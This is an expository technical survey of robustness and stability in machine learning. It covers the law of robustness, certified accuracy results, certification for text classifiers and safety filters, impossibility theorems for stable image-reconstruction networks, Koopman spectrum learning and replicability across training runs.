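If colour values vary by about 0.25 around their average, a CIFAR-10 photograph is at a distance of about 14 from the average photograph. A distance of 0.084 on a sphere of radius 1 becomes 1.2 on a sphere of radius 14. The ResNet-56 changed its answer when the image moved by 0.07. This is only one image, but it also suggests that ordinary training leaves boundaries much closer to images than geometry requires.

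### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, use the same geometry to connect robustness with the size of a network. Suppose the labels contain some random noise, and a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions so closely that its training error is below the noise level. Then, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise it goes, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

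$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, a model with as many parameters as images has a constant of about 55. With 5 million parameters the constant is 5.5, and a constant of order 1 requires about 150 million parameters.

The proof first considers a single function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before anyone sees the data. Isoperimetry means that $f$ is nearly constant over most of the space:

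$$\Pr\left[|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\geq t\right]\leq 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

where $c$ depends on the data source. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, $+1$ or $-1$. Whatever the average of $f$, it is at least 1 away from one of these two values, so a perfect fit requires $f$ to be that far from its average on about half of the images. For $L=10$ and $c=1$, the chance of this for one image is at most about 4 in 10 million. For 25,000 images together it is about $10^{-159{,}000}$.

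If a model has 50,000 parameters, each with 1,000 distinguishable settings, training can choose among $10^{150{,}000}$ functions. Even so, the chance that any of them has $L\leq10$ and fits the labels is only about $10^{-9{,}000}$. In general, the number of functions grows exponentially with $p$, and the chance that a given function fits the labels shrinks exponentially with $nd/L^2$, so a fit requires $L^2$ to be at least of order $nd/p$.

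Bubeck and Sellke also show that the trade-off is close to the best possible. A model can store every training image with its label and place a smooth bump on each image, with its height set by the label. This takes $n(d+1)$ parameters and keeps the Lipschitz constant of order 1.

However, the formula gives only an order of magnitude. With 60,000 parameters, the counting example would no longer rule out $L=10$, although the formula suggests that 1.5 million are necessary. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states the theorem with an explicit factor of at most 1/512, which reduces the 55 to 0.11 even before the logarithms are included. The law also assumes inputs about 1 apart. CIFAR-10 photographs are about 20 apart when colour values run from 0 to 1, so rescaling them to be about 1 apart raises a network's constant from 1 to about 20, for which the formula requires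 fewer than 400,000 parameters.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of sources that do. The labels must be noisy, since otherwise a small, smooth model might fit them perfectly. The weights must not be extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke show that a three-layer network could otherwise encode a great deal in a few weights. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version that does not assume isoperimetry.

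A more serious objection is that the Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope anywhere, including places where no image lies. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope, so a large constant does not imply that typical images have adversarial examples nearby. The law shows that robust fitting takes many parameters, but training may not use them well, so a large model is not necessarily smooth. The trade-off can also be avoided by stopping training before the model fits the noise.

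Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks, though they called the comparison highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, since images do not vary in every possible way. For MNIST, the law then suggests 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion, which would mean that networks were still too small to be robust. The largest LipNeXt model, at 2 billion parameters, is also below that range.

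### Results on standard images

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a classifier's true robust accuracy, because some predictions are stable even though they haven't been proven to be. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack may lower it. Many defences that looked robust turned out not to be when they were tested more thoroughly.

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracies among the Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues compare on CIFAR-10 when all train with extra, computer-generated images. The table shows LipNeXt's best results on three data sets of smaller images. The Tiny-ImageNet model used no generated images.

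| Data set and model size | Unchanged images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 512 million weights | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On full ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with 2 billion weights reaches 57.0% on unchanged images and 41.2% at radius 0.14. The previous best, a network with 86 million weights that also trained on generated images, reached 40.7% at that radius, so the much larger size gained little. At radius 1 the gain is clearer, from 14.2% to 22.4%. But Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% at radius 1 with smoothing in 2019. Their guarantee was probabilistic and they tested only 500 images, yet the gap shows how much accuracy is still lost when the certificate must be deterministic. LipNeXt also trains with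 low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that its limit of 1 therefore depends on rounding throughout the computation.

The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is about 74%, with changes to each colour value limited to the usual 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues achieved it in 2024 using 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and Brau and colleagues still list it as the record in 2026. Bartoldson's team fitted a trend that suggests reaching the expected plateau of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many. The test allows distances of up to 1.74, four times the largest radius in the table, so the 74% is not directly comparable with the certified figures.

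Most such results come from AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a standard combination of four attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested one network with 50 million weights on 1,000 ImageNet images. The network's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.6% under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

### Certificates for language models

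A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens, and Gaussian noise can't be added to a token. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason certification needs a new formulation for text. Lipschitz bounds are also a problem for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their attention layers average information from different tokens, with weights that depend on products of the inputs. The larger the inputs, the more a small change can shift these weights, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

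One solution is to count edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) instead of measuring distances. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier by Abad Rocamora and colleagues whose layers have known Lipschitz constants with respect to the number of edits. A single run of the classifier is then enough to certify that a certain number of edits cannot change the label.

Smoothing works for text if we blank out words instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose a classifier labels many copies of a 100-word message, each showing only 10 randomly chosen words, and the majority label wins. If someone replaces two words, the label can change only on copies that show at least one of them, about 19% of the total. A 70% majority for "harmless" could fall to 51% at worst, so the verdict would stay the same. Replacing three words affects 27% of copies and could reverse it. The drawback is that the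 classifier must judge each copy from a tenth of the message.

Repeated calls to a large model also take a lot of compute. *CluCERT* (2025) is designed to reduce this computation, and it computes its certified radius on a filtered version of the text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that standard smoothing takes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, and studies how far the radius shrinks with fewer. It certifies whether a model's response is harmful or harmless, not its wording. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate for safety filters that judge text and images together. The certificate covers changed tokens and small image changes at once.

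The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the same meaning, yet it falls far outside a radius of two changed words. Replacing "always" with "never" changes only one word, so it stays inside that radius even when it changes the correct label.

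## Stable networks that exist but cannot be computed

A certified radius describes a network that is already trained. It does not show whether any training algorithm can produce a network that is both accurate and stable. For some problems, mathematicians can prove that such a network exists but that no algorithm can find it. The work behind this result began with errors in medical images.

### Blood vessels that are not there

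An MRI scanner records a list of measurements $y$, which depend on the patient's image $x$ through a matrix $A$ and some noise $e$:

$$y=Ax+e.$$

A hospital can shorten a scan by taking fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Many images then fit the data, and a neural network can learn from earlier scans which one to choose.

In 2020, Facebook and New York University ran fastMRI, a competition for such networks. Colbrook's lecture slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, show some of the failures. One network drew a false blood vessel, possibly because the patient had surgical staples. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Three images with such errors scored between 0.938 and 0.964 on a standard measure of similarity to the true image, where 1 is a perfect match.

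In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022), Colbrook, Antun and Hansen tested AUTOMAP, a network whose developers had claimed "superior immunity to noise". They searched for small changes to a brain image that would most harm the network's reconstruction, and found some that deformed it completely.

Accuracy can itself cause this kind of instability. Suppose two images are a distance of 1 apart but their measurements differ by only 0.001. If a network recovers both images to within 0.1, its outputs for them are at least 0.8 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 800. A stable network must get at least one of the two images wrong, which is harmless only if that image never occurs in practice.

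### What the theorem states

Older reconstruction methods choose a simple image that fits the data. One common version solves

$$\min_x \lVert x\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert Ax-y\rVert_2\leq\eta,$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $x$ and $\eta$ is the permitted misfit. Colbrook and colleagues study this problem and two variants that penalize the misfit instead of limiting it. They first prove that for every matrix and every finite set of measurements, some network maps those measurements to correct solutions.

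An algorithm for computing this network receives the matrix and the measurements as rounded numbers, which are available to any precision. The $n$-th version is accurate to within $2^{-n}$. These rounded versions count as training data in the theorem, so "unlimited data" means unlimited precision, not an unlimited number of patients.

The theorem states that for any image size $N\geq2$, any smaller number of measurements $m$, and any whole numbers $K\geq3$ and $L\geq1$, there is a class of problems, all with condition numbers of at most 1, for which the following all hold.

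| Largest error allowed | Can an algorithm guarantee it? | Training data needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-K}$ ($K$ digits) | No | No amount is enough |
| $10^{-(K-1)}$ ($K-1$ digits) | Yes | No upper limit |
| $10^{-(K-2)}$ ($K-2$ digits) | Yes | $L$, which may be 1 |

Randomized training does not remove the barrier. At $K$ digits, no randomized algorithm can succeed on every problem in the class with probability above one half. At $K-1$ digits, for any randomized algorithm, any data limit $M$ and any probability $p$ below $1-1/(N+1-m)$, there is a problem in the class on which the algorithm, with probability greater than $p$, either misses the target or needs more than $M$ pieces of training data.

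### A scanner with two pixels

An image with two pixels and a single measurement is enough to show how all this can happen. Let the scanner measure

$$x_1+(1+\delta)x_2=1,$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny number that depends on the scanner. The reconstruction should minimize $|x_1|+|x_2|$. If $\delta$ is positive, the second pixel counts for slightly more, so the cheapest solution puts all the brightness there. If $\delta$ is negative, all the brightness goes into the first pixel. If $\delta=0$, any split is equally good.

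A suitable network exists for every scanner, since it only has to put all the brightness into the right pixel. It is also stable, because its output changes by about as much as the measurement does. Deciding which of the two networks to use, however, is hard.

Suppose an algorithm receives data from a scanner with $\delta=0$. It must return a network after determining $\delta$ to some finite precision, say to within a billionth. Scanners with $\delta$ equal to plus or minus half a billionth could have produced the same rounded numbers, so the algorithm would return the same network for them. But their correct images are about 1.41 apart, so the network is wrong by at least 0.7 on one of them. A randomized algorithm can choose between a network that suits one scanner and a network that suits the other, but for one of the two scanners it returns a good network at most half the time.

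*The extended Smale's 9th problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) applies the same kind of argument to a wider range of problems. Greater computing power does not help, because the rounded data do not determine the answer. Colbrook and colleagues point out that their theorem holds even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. A condition number normally indicates when rounding errors will have large effects, but it may not reveal this problem, as in the two-pixel example, where the condition number of $AA^*$ is 1.

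If the class contains no scanner with $\delta=0$, an algorithm can raise the precision until the sign of $\delta$ is clear. The algorithm always finishes, but $\delta$ may be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every scanner. The middle row of the table describes this case.

The digit thresholds in the theorem come from scaling the measurement. For $K=3$, let the class contain scanners with a measurement of 0.003, where $\delta$ may be zero, and scanners with a measurement of 0.03, where $\delta$ must be nonzero. The first kind makes an error of 0.001 impossible to guarantee. The second kind makes an error of 0.01 possible only with unlimited precision. An all-black image already achieves an error of 0.1, because it is always within about 0.03 of the solution. The theorem counts correct digits by absolute error, which is a poor measure of quality when the image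 is faint.

Colbrook also reports a numerical test of two types of network on three classes of problems, with 20 pixels, 19 measurements and 8,000 samples. The networks' errors were 0.26 to 0.30 on the first class, where the target was 0.1, about 0.003 on the second, where it was 0.001, and 0.0000015 to 0.000003 on the third, where it was 0.000001. Each network achieved $K-1$ digits but not $K$, as the theorem predicts, and improving the precision of the data from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-30}$ made almost no difference. However, a test of two methods cannot show that every other method would fail.

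### Counting limits

In the two-pixel example, an algorithm could make a new guess each time the precision improves. If $\delta$ is not zero, the guesses are eventually all correct, and if $\delta$ is zero, either guess is correct. The algorithm solves the problem in the limit, but it cannot determine when to stop. Approaching the right network in this way is weaker than computing it to a guaranteed accuracy, but stronger than knowing only that it exists.

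Some problems are harder still, because they require several limits in succession. The solvability complexity index is the smallest number $k$ of limits for which

$$\text{answer}=\lim_{n_k\to\infty}\cdots\lim_{n_1\to\infty}\Gamma_{n_k,\dots,n_1},$$

where each $\Gamma$ is an algorithm that reads only finitely many pieces of information. The index is 0 if a single such algorithm gives the exact answer.

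We can test whether an endless list of 0s and 1s contains a 1 by reading it in order, answering "no" until a 1 appears and "yes" from then on. This takes one limit. We can test whether the list contains infinitely many 1s by checking whether the first $n_1$ entries contain at least $n_2$ of them, and letting first $n_1$ and then $n_2$ grow without bound. If we take the limits in the opposite order, the answer is always "no", because a fixed number of entries cannot contain ever more 1s.

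A single limit is not enough to answer the second question. Against any proposed algorithm, an adversary can extend the list with 0s until the algorithm answers "no", then with 1s until it answers "yes", and so on. Either the algorithm keeps switching and never settles on an answer, or it stops switching at some point and is wrong about the list that continues with the same digit forever.

### Stable networks for MRI

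Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network. The two-pixel scanner fails because two very different images fit the data with almost the same sum of absolute values. Suppose instead that a scanner measures $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_3$, and that only one of three pixels is bright. The only change the scanner cannot detect is adding the same amount $t$ to all three pixels. Starting from the image $(1,0,0)$, this raises the sum of absolute values by at least $|t|$ and moves the image by $1.73|t|$. Any image that fits the data and has a sum at most 0.01 above the minimum is therefore within about 0.017 of the correct image.

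The robust null space property extends this requirement to larger images. It ensures that a change the scanner barely detects cannot be concentrated in a few components. Natural images are approximately sparse in wavelets, meaning a few simple patterns at different scales describe them well. Colbrook and colleagues prove that suitable random choices of MRI measurements have the property for such images with high probability.

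Their networks, called FIRENETs, carry out the steps of an optimization method as successive layers. With a number of layers proportional to $n$, the error is at most a constant times

$$\Delta+e^{-n},$$

where $\Delta$ bounds the noise plus the image's distance from the nearest sparse one. Each tenfold reduction in the second term therefore adds only a fixed number of layers.

In the AUTOMAP experiment, the team repeated the search for harmful changes on a FIRENET, using the same image and measurements. They allowed changes at least as large as those that had broken AUTOMAP and put more effort into tuning the search. The reconstruction error was at most of the same order of magnitude as the change. Adding FIRENET layers after AUTOMAP also repaired AUTOMAP's output. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* acknowledges that other tests may exist, so the proof matters more than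 the search.

An algorithm produced a stable network for the same scan, so AUTOMAP's failure was not a case of the impossibility theorem. The theorem does not identify why a particular network is unstable.

Adding noise during training is a simpler remedy, but it can hide details. In one experiment, a U-net, a common type of image network, became stable when trained with noise on pictures of ellipses, but it almost entirely washed out a small detail of a kind absent from the training set. In a medical scan, such a detail could be a tumour. A FIRENET may also lose details that do not fit its wavelet model, because its guarantee allows an error of order $\Delta$.

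*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, training a ReLU network with a fixed architecture produces an inaccurate or unstable network, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), which works on practical remedies for unstable image reconstruction, takes the imaging results as evidence that accurate, stable networks can be computed under some conditions but not others.

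### Learning how a system changes

The same questions arise when the goal is to learn how a physical system moves. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) consider systems whose state $x$ becomes $F(x)$ at the next step, where $F$ is unknown and must be learned from pairs of successive states. According to the University of Cambridge, *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026.

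Their main tool is the Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$, which turns any measurable quantity $g$ into its value one step later:

$$[\mathcal{K}g](x)=g(F(x)).$$

This operator is linear even if $F$ is not, so researchers can look for patterns that are multiplied by a number $\lambda$ at every step. A pattern with $\lambda=0.996$ shrinks by 0.4% per step, and a yearly cycle in monthly data has $\lambda=e^{i\pi/6}$, which rotates it by a twelfth of a full turn each month. Roughly, the spectrum is the set of $\lambda$ for which some pattern behaves this way exactly or as nearly as we like.

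Colbrook and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the spectrum of every continuous, reversible, area-preserving map of a disk in a single limit, however much data it uses. The same is true of smooth, reversible maps of an interval, even with uniform bounds on their derivatives. For any randomized algorithm, there is a map in the class on which it has at most a 50% chance of converging.

The proof for the disk resembles the game with 0s and 1s. A tiny change to a map can change its spectrum drastically. If a disk turns by exactly a third of a turn at each step, every point returns after three steps and the spectrum contains three numbers. If the angle is off by a tiny irrational fraction of a turn, the spectrum is a whole circle. The adversary waits until the algorithm's output is close to one spectrum. The algorithm has then read only finitely many data points, so the adversary can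 alter the map without changing any of them and produce a very different spectrum. Repeating this on a sequence of nested disks gives a limiting map for which the algorithm's output never converges.

Colbrook and colleagues also show how many limits are necessary and sufficient under different assumptions. A modulus of continuity bounds how far apart nearby states can move in one step, and a known Lipschitz constant provides one.

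| What is known about the system | Limits needed to learn the spectrum |
|---|---|
| It preserves volume and has a known modulus of continuity | 1, with error bounds |
| It has a known modulus of continuity | 2 |
| It is continuous and preserves volume | 2 |
| It is continuous | 3 |

The known modulus lets the algorithm calculate how many quantities it can reliably track with the available data. Without it, averages may converge so slowly that no rule can determine when there are enough data. Volume preservation rules out temporary effects that could be mistaken for lasting patterns.

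Even with both assumptions, no algorithm can determine in one limit whether a system has any exact pattern with $\lambda\neq1$, because over a finite time a permanent oscillation can look the same as one that fades extremely slowly. Two limits are enough, and one is enough to find approximate patterns with a known error. This matters for autoencoders trained to find coordinates in which a system's motion becomes linear. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (2025) notes that, for many such problems, researchers are still working to prove how many limits are necessary.

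Colbrook and colleagues tested their method on monthly satellite maps of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. It identified 17 reliable values of $\lambda$ among many spurious ones, including slowly decaying patterns concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas. They then predicted where there would be open water up to six months ahead. Beyond the first month, their forecasts were more accurate than those of IceNet, a deep network with 44 million weights, and SEAS5, a leading physical model. Their model had about 260,000 parameters and trained on a laptop in under a second. These results are good evidence that the method is useful, but they do not directly test the theorem, because a shrinking ice cover is unlikely to preserve volume and 43 years of data are far from a limit.

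Other kinds of prior knowledge give other guarantees. Chandler's *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that builds physical constraints into a model. These constraints keep the model's predictions bounded so that they cannot grow to impossible values, though they can still be wrong.

### A conjecture about language models

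Colbrook and colleagues suggest that their systems "may also shed light" on false statements by language models. A language model generates text one step at a time, and a small change in the prompt can lead to a very different answer, much as chaotic systems amplify small differences. The Brighter Side's *Scientists reveal limits of AI* goes further and says hallucination reflects the same instability.

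The study does not prove this, because its theorems concern learning a spectrum from data, not the truth of sentences. A model can also state a falsehood in its first few words, before errors have had time to grow. The impossibility results also need infinitely many possible states. Colbrook and colleagues note that when the number of states is finite, one algorithm can compute the spectrum with known error bounds. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has finitely many possible texts, though far too many for that algorithm to be practical.

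### How much the hard cases matter

One objection is that these proofs build special problems to defeat a given algorithm. In the two-pixel example, if $\delta$ were a random number between −1 and 1, knowing it to within a millionth would reveal its sign in all but about one case in a million. But matrices used in practice are not random. The entries of the cosine transform used in the numerical test repeat exactly, up to their signs, so exact ties are more plausible there.

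Colbrook and colleagues reply that the failures in their study are "not rare pathological cases". They point out that the classes include widely studied systems and that the same mechanisms work in higher dimensions. This shows that common assumptions such as smoothness do not guarantee success, but not that a typical smooth system is hard to learn. The 50% limit is not evidence of that either, because it applies to the chance of converging on a specially built system, not to the share of systems on which learning fails.

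Their reply is more convincing when it argues that the hard cases were useful. Those cases exposed the two obstacles that led directly to the conditions under which the new algorithm converges, and a user can check whether those conditions are reasonable for a given system. For imaging, *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, a summary for general readers, stresses that "not all AI is inherently flawed". But it also concludes that AI is reliable only in specific areas and with specific methods. That is more than the theorem proves, because a network can work well on every scan a hospital takes even if nobody can guarantee it in advance.

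## How far the definitions fit neural networks and language models

The theorems about learning algorithms assume independent examples from one data source, and most also assume a bounded loss or a simple concept class. Some require two runs to return exactly the same hypothesis. Large models don't fully meet any of these conditions, and each unmet condition removes different guarantees.

### Where the assumptions fail

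Developers take much of a language model's training text from the web, where many documents are copies of others, then train the model further on selected instructions and its own replies. These examples are neither independent nor from one source, so the swapping proof no longer bounds the generalization gap. Differential privacy still applies because its definition covers every possible sample, but it protects only one record at a time. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and we ignore $\delta$, replacing ten copies of the same document can change the probability of an outcome by up to a factor of 2.7.

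People also use trained models on prompts that differ from the training text, but population loss measures errors only on data from the same source as that text. A certified radius still holds for these prompts because it applies to a single input, regardless of where that input came from.

The usual training loss of a language model is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. This loss has no upper limit, so high-probability bounds for losses between 0 and 1 do not apply. Spreading a small part of the model's probability evenly over all tokens limits the loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, spreading 1% this way gives every token a probability of at least one in 5 million. The loss is then at most about 15.4, and the change raises it by at most about 0.01. The bounds apply again after rescaling, but they are about 15 times looser.

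The concept class is a harder problem. A single artificial neuron with one input and real-valued weights can represent every cut-off rule, so the class of functions that a network can represent has infinite Littlestone dimension. No algorithm that learns such a class from every realizable source can be private or replicable, even with a shared seed. The class is finite on a computer, which stores weights in a limited number of bits, but a billion 16-bit weights allow up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ functions. The general upper limit on the list's length for a finite class is about half the number of functions.

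Exact agreement is the condition furthest from practice. Two training runs of a large network almost never produce the same function, so its global stability is close to zero. It would be close to zero whether the two versions disagreed on 1% of inputs or on 30%, a difference that matters a great deal to users.

### Asking for similar predictions

Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, propose three weaker requirements. Pointwise replicability considers one input at a time. For every data source $D$ and every input $x$, two runs with a shared seed $r$ must satisfy

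$$\Pr_{S,S',r}\left[A(S;r)(x)\neq A(S';r)(x)\right]<\rho.$$

Approximate replicability compares whole hypotheses but allows them to differ on a share $\gamma$ of fresh inputs:

$$\Pr_{S,S',r}\left[\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[A(S;r)(x)\neq A(S';r)(x)\right]>\gamma\right]<\rho.$$

Semi-replicability keeps the demand for identical hypotheses, but the two teams also share a pool of unlabelled inputs.

Every class with finite VC dimension is learnable under each of these definitions, including cut-off rules on real numbers, which cannot be learned with exact replicability. The table shows the number of samples needed in the agnostic setting, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\alpha$ the permitted excess loss. The last column uses $d=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=\rho=\gamma=0.1$. All figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

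| Requirement | Main term in the number of labelled examples | Example, with all terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | $d/\alpha^2$ | 100,000 |
| Pointwise | $d/(\rho^2\alpha^2)$ | 11 million |
| Approximate | $d/(\gamma^2\alpha^2)$ | 12 million |
| Semi-replicable | $d^2/(\rho^2\alpha^2)$ | 10 billion, plus 10,000 shared unlabelled inputs |

Hopkins and colleagues prove that no method can substantially improve on the main terms for pointwise and semi-replicable learning. They prove the same for approximate replicability when $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are equal, as in the example.

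Their pointwise method works with any accurate learner. A team trains about $1/\rho^2$ models on separate samples and, for each input, finds the share of models that output "stop". The team outputs "stop" if that share exceeds a random cut-off, drawn from the shared seed separately for each input. Two teams disagree about an input only if its cut-off falls between their shares, which are close together when each team trains enough models. At $\rho=0.1$, each team needs on the order of 100 training runs on fresh data, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

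On average, the combined procedure is wrong as often as the models it combines, but it can do much worse when there are few distinct inputs. Suppose all signs are stop signs, half of them faded and half bright, and the learner is equally likely to return a rule that mislabels only the faded signs or one that mislabels only the bright signs. With random cut-offs, the combined procedure mislabels each design half the time and both designs a quarter of the time. An anonymous reviewer found this flaw in an earlier version of the paper. The corrected method learns the labels of common inputs directly, which adds smaller terms to its resource requirements.

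All three definitions require a shared seed. For any class with VC dimension 2 or more, Hopkins and colleagues use the Poincaré–Miranda theorem to show that no sufficiently accurate learner without a shared seed can guarantee that 99% of pairs of runs agree on at least half of the inputs. The proof uses two inputs with noisy labels. For some data distribution, two hypotheses that disagree on both inputs each appear in at least a tenth of runs, so at least 2% of pairs of runs disagree on both inputs. The proof needs noisy labels because any two accurate runs must approximately agree when some rule fits the labels perfectly.

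Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, avoid the seed by studying numerical predictions instead of labels. They measure the disagreement $D(f_1,f_2)$ between two models by the average squared difference of their predictions. If $\bar f$ is the average of the two models and MSE stands for mean squared error, then

$$D(f_1,f_2)=2\left(\text{MSE}(f_1)+\text{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\text{MSE}(\bar f)\right).$$

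Averaging two models that disagree a lot would therefore reduce the error a lot. But the average of two networks is itself a network of twice the size. If doubling the size hardly reduces the error, the two networks cannot disagree much. Let $R_n$ be the lowest error that any network of size $n$ can achieve. If both models come within $\varepsilon$ of it, then

$$D(f_1,f_2)\leq 4\left(R_n-R_{2n}+\varepsilon\right).$$

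For example, suppose doubling a network's size lowers the best error from 0.100 to 0.098. If training finds the best network, $D$ is at most 0.008, so the typical difference between predictions is at most about 0.09. If training ends 0.01 above the best error, these bounds rise to 0.048 and 0.22.

This result applies to ordinary training methods and does not require the models to be accurate. Eaton and colleagues point out that error often falls with network size like a constant plus a multiple of $n^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is now an exponent, typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. The part of the bound other than $\varepsilon$ then falls at the same rate. Halving that part requires a network four times as large when $\gamma=0.5$, but about a million times as large when $\gamma=0.05$. The main weakness is $\varepsilon$, since nobody can check how close a real network is to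 the best one of its size. Similar predictions can also lead to different decisions, as when scores of 0.49 and 0.51 fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.5.

Exact agreement is still possible for small parts of a large system. Conformal prediction adds a threshold to a finished model so that it returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. Users choose the threshold on held-out examples so that the set contains the right answer, say, 90% of the time. Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026), in *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, found that two independent calibrations gave different answer sets on 45% of contexts for the language model Llama-3.2-1B and on 76% for GPT-2. If both calibrations round their thresholds up to the same random grid, generated from a shared seed, the sets are identical with any chosen probability below 1.

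In the most favourable case, their theorem requires about 115,000 examples for 90% agreement, with the share of right answers between 87.5% and 95%. The number they prove necessary has the same form but is about 58,000 times smaller, so the theory determines how the required number grows but not how large it is. Making exact agreement more common can also reduce approximate agreement. On small real data sets, Papamichalis and colleagues raised the rate of identical thresholds from 0 to 90%, but agreement on individual inputs sometimes fell. When the rounded thresholds differed, they differed by at least a whole grid cell.

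### How much retrained models disagree

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a training procedure can return many models with equal test accuracy but different behaviour on other data. In the example where every stop sign is on a grey pole, one training run may learn to recognize the sign and another the pole, and both may get the same test score.

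Models can also disagree on data from the same source as their training data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks ten times on each of nine chemistry data sets, using random resamples of the same training set. Depending on the data set, two runs differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases. On BACE, a set of molecules labelled by whether they block a certain enzyme, accuracy differed by 1.8 points and 16.1% of labels changed. Average accuracy was 77.9%, so about a third of each model's errors were cases the other model got right.

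The resamples only approximate the fresh samples in the definition of replicability, because any two share about 40% of the original examples. The test cases also resemble the training data, so these figures don't measure how much the models' predictions would differ under the kind of shift that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

Averaging models reduced the disagreement only if the models had different training data. Averaging five networks trained on five resamples cut the share of changed labels by 40% to 54%. Three common methods that vary the weights but not the data, including averaging networks trained on the same resample, had no consistent effect. Prastalo and Jablonka also trained pairs of networks on different resamples with a penalty for disagreeing. On BACE, this reduced the share of changed labels from 16.1% to 5.7%, though they had used BACE to choose the penalty's strength.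 On seven of the other eight data sets, the method still beat averaging two separately trained networks.

For language models, most studies keep the training data fixed and change only the seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty such pre-training runs and measures agreement on science questions by Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If each model's answers are spread evenly over four options, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

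Models can have nearly the same average loss and still make different predictions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters that differed only in their random seeds had losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Averaging their predictions lowered the loss, which could not happen if the predictions were all the same.

Larger language models trained from different random seeds may agree more with one another. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models' next-token probabilities throughout training. After an early phase of agreement, the models diverged. Only the larger ones then slowly became more alike again, and even then agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones. The effect of size fits the bound by Eaton and colleagues, which shrinks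 as networks grow, although the experiment did not test that bound.

The seed also matters in fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances across five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points on the three most variable language tasks it lists. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 4.4 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they tested. Three runs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. If the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, reliably detecting a 4.4-point improvement would take about 21 runs of each recipe.

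### Different answers to the same prompt

A trained model can also give different outputs for the same input. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

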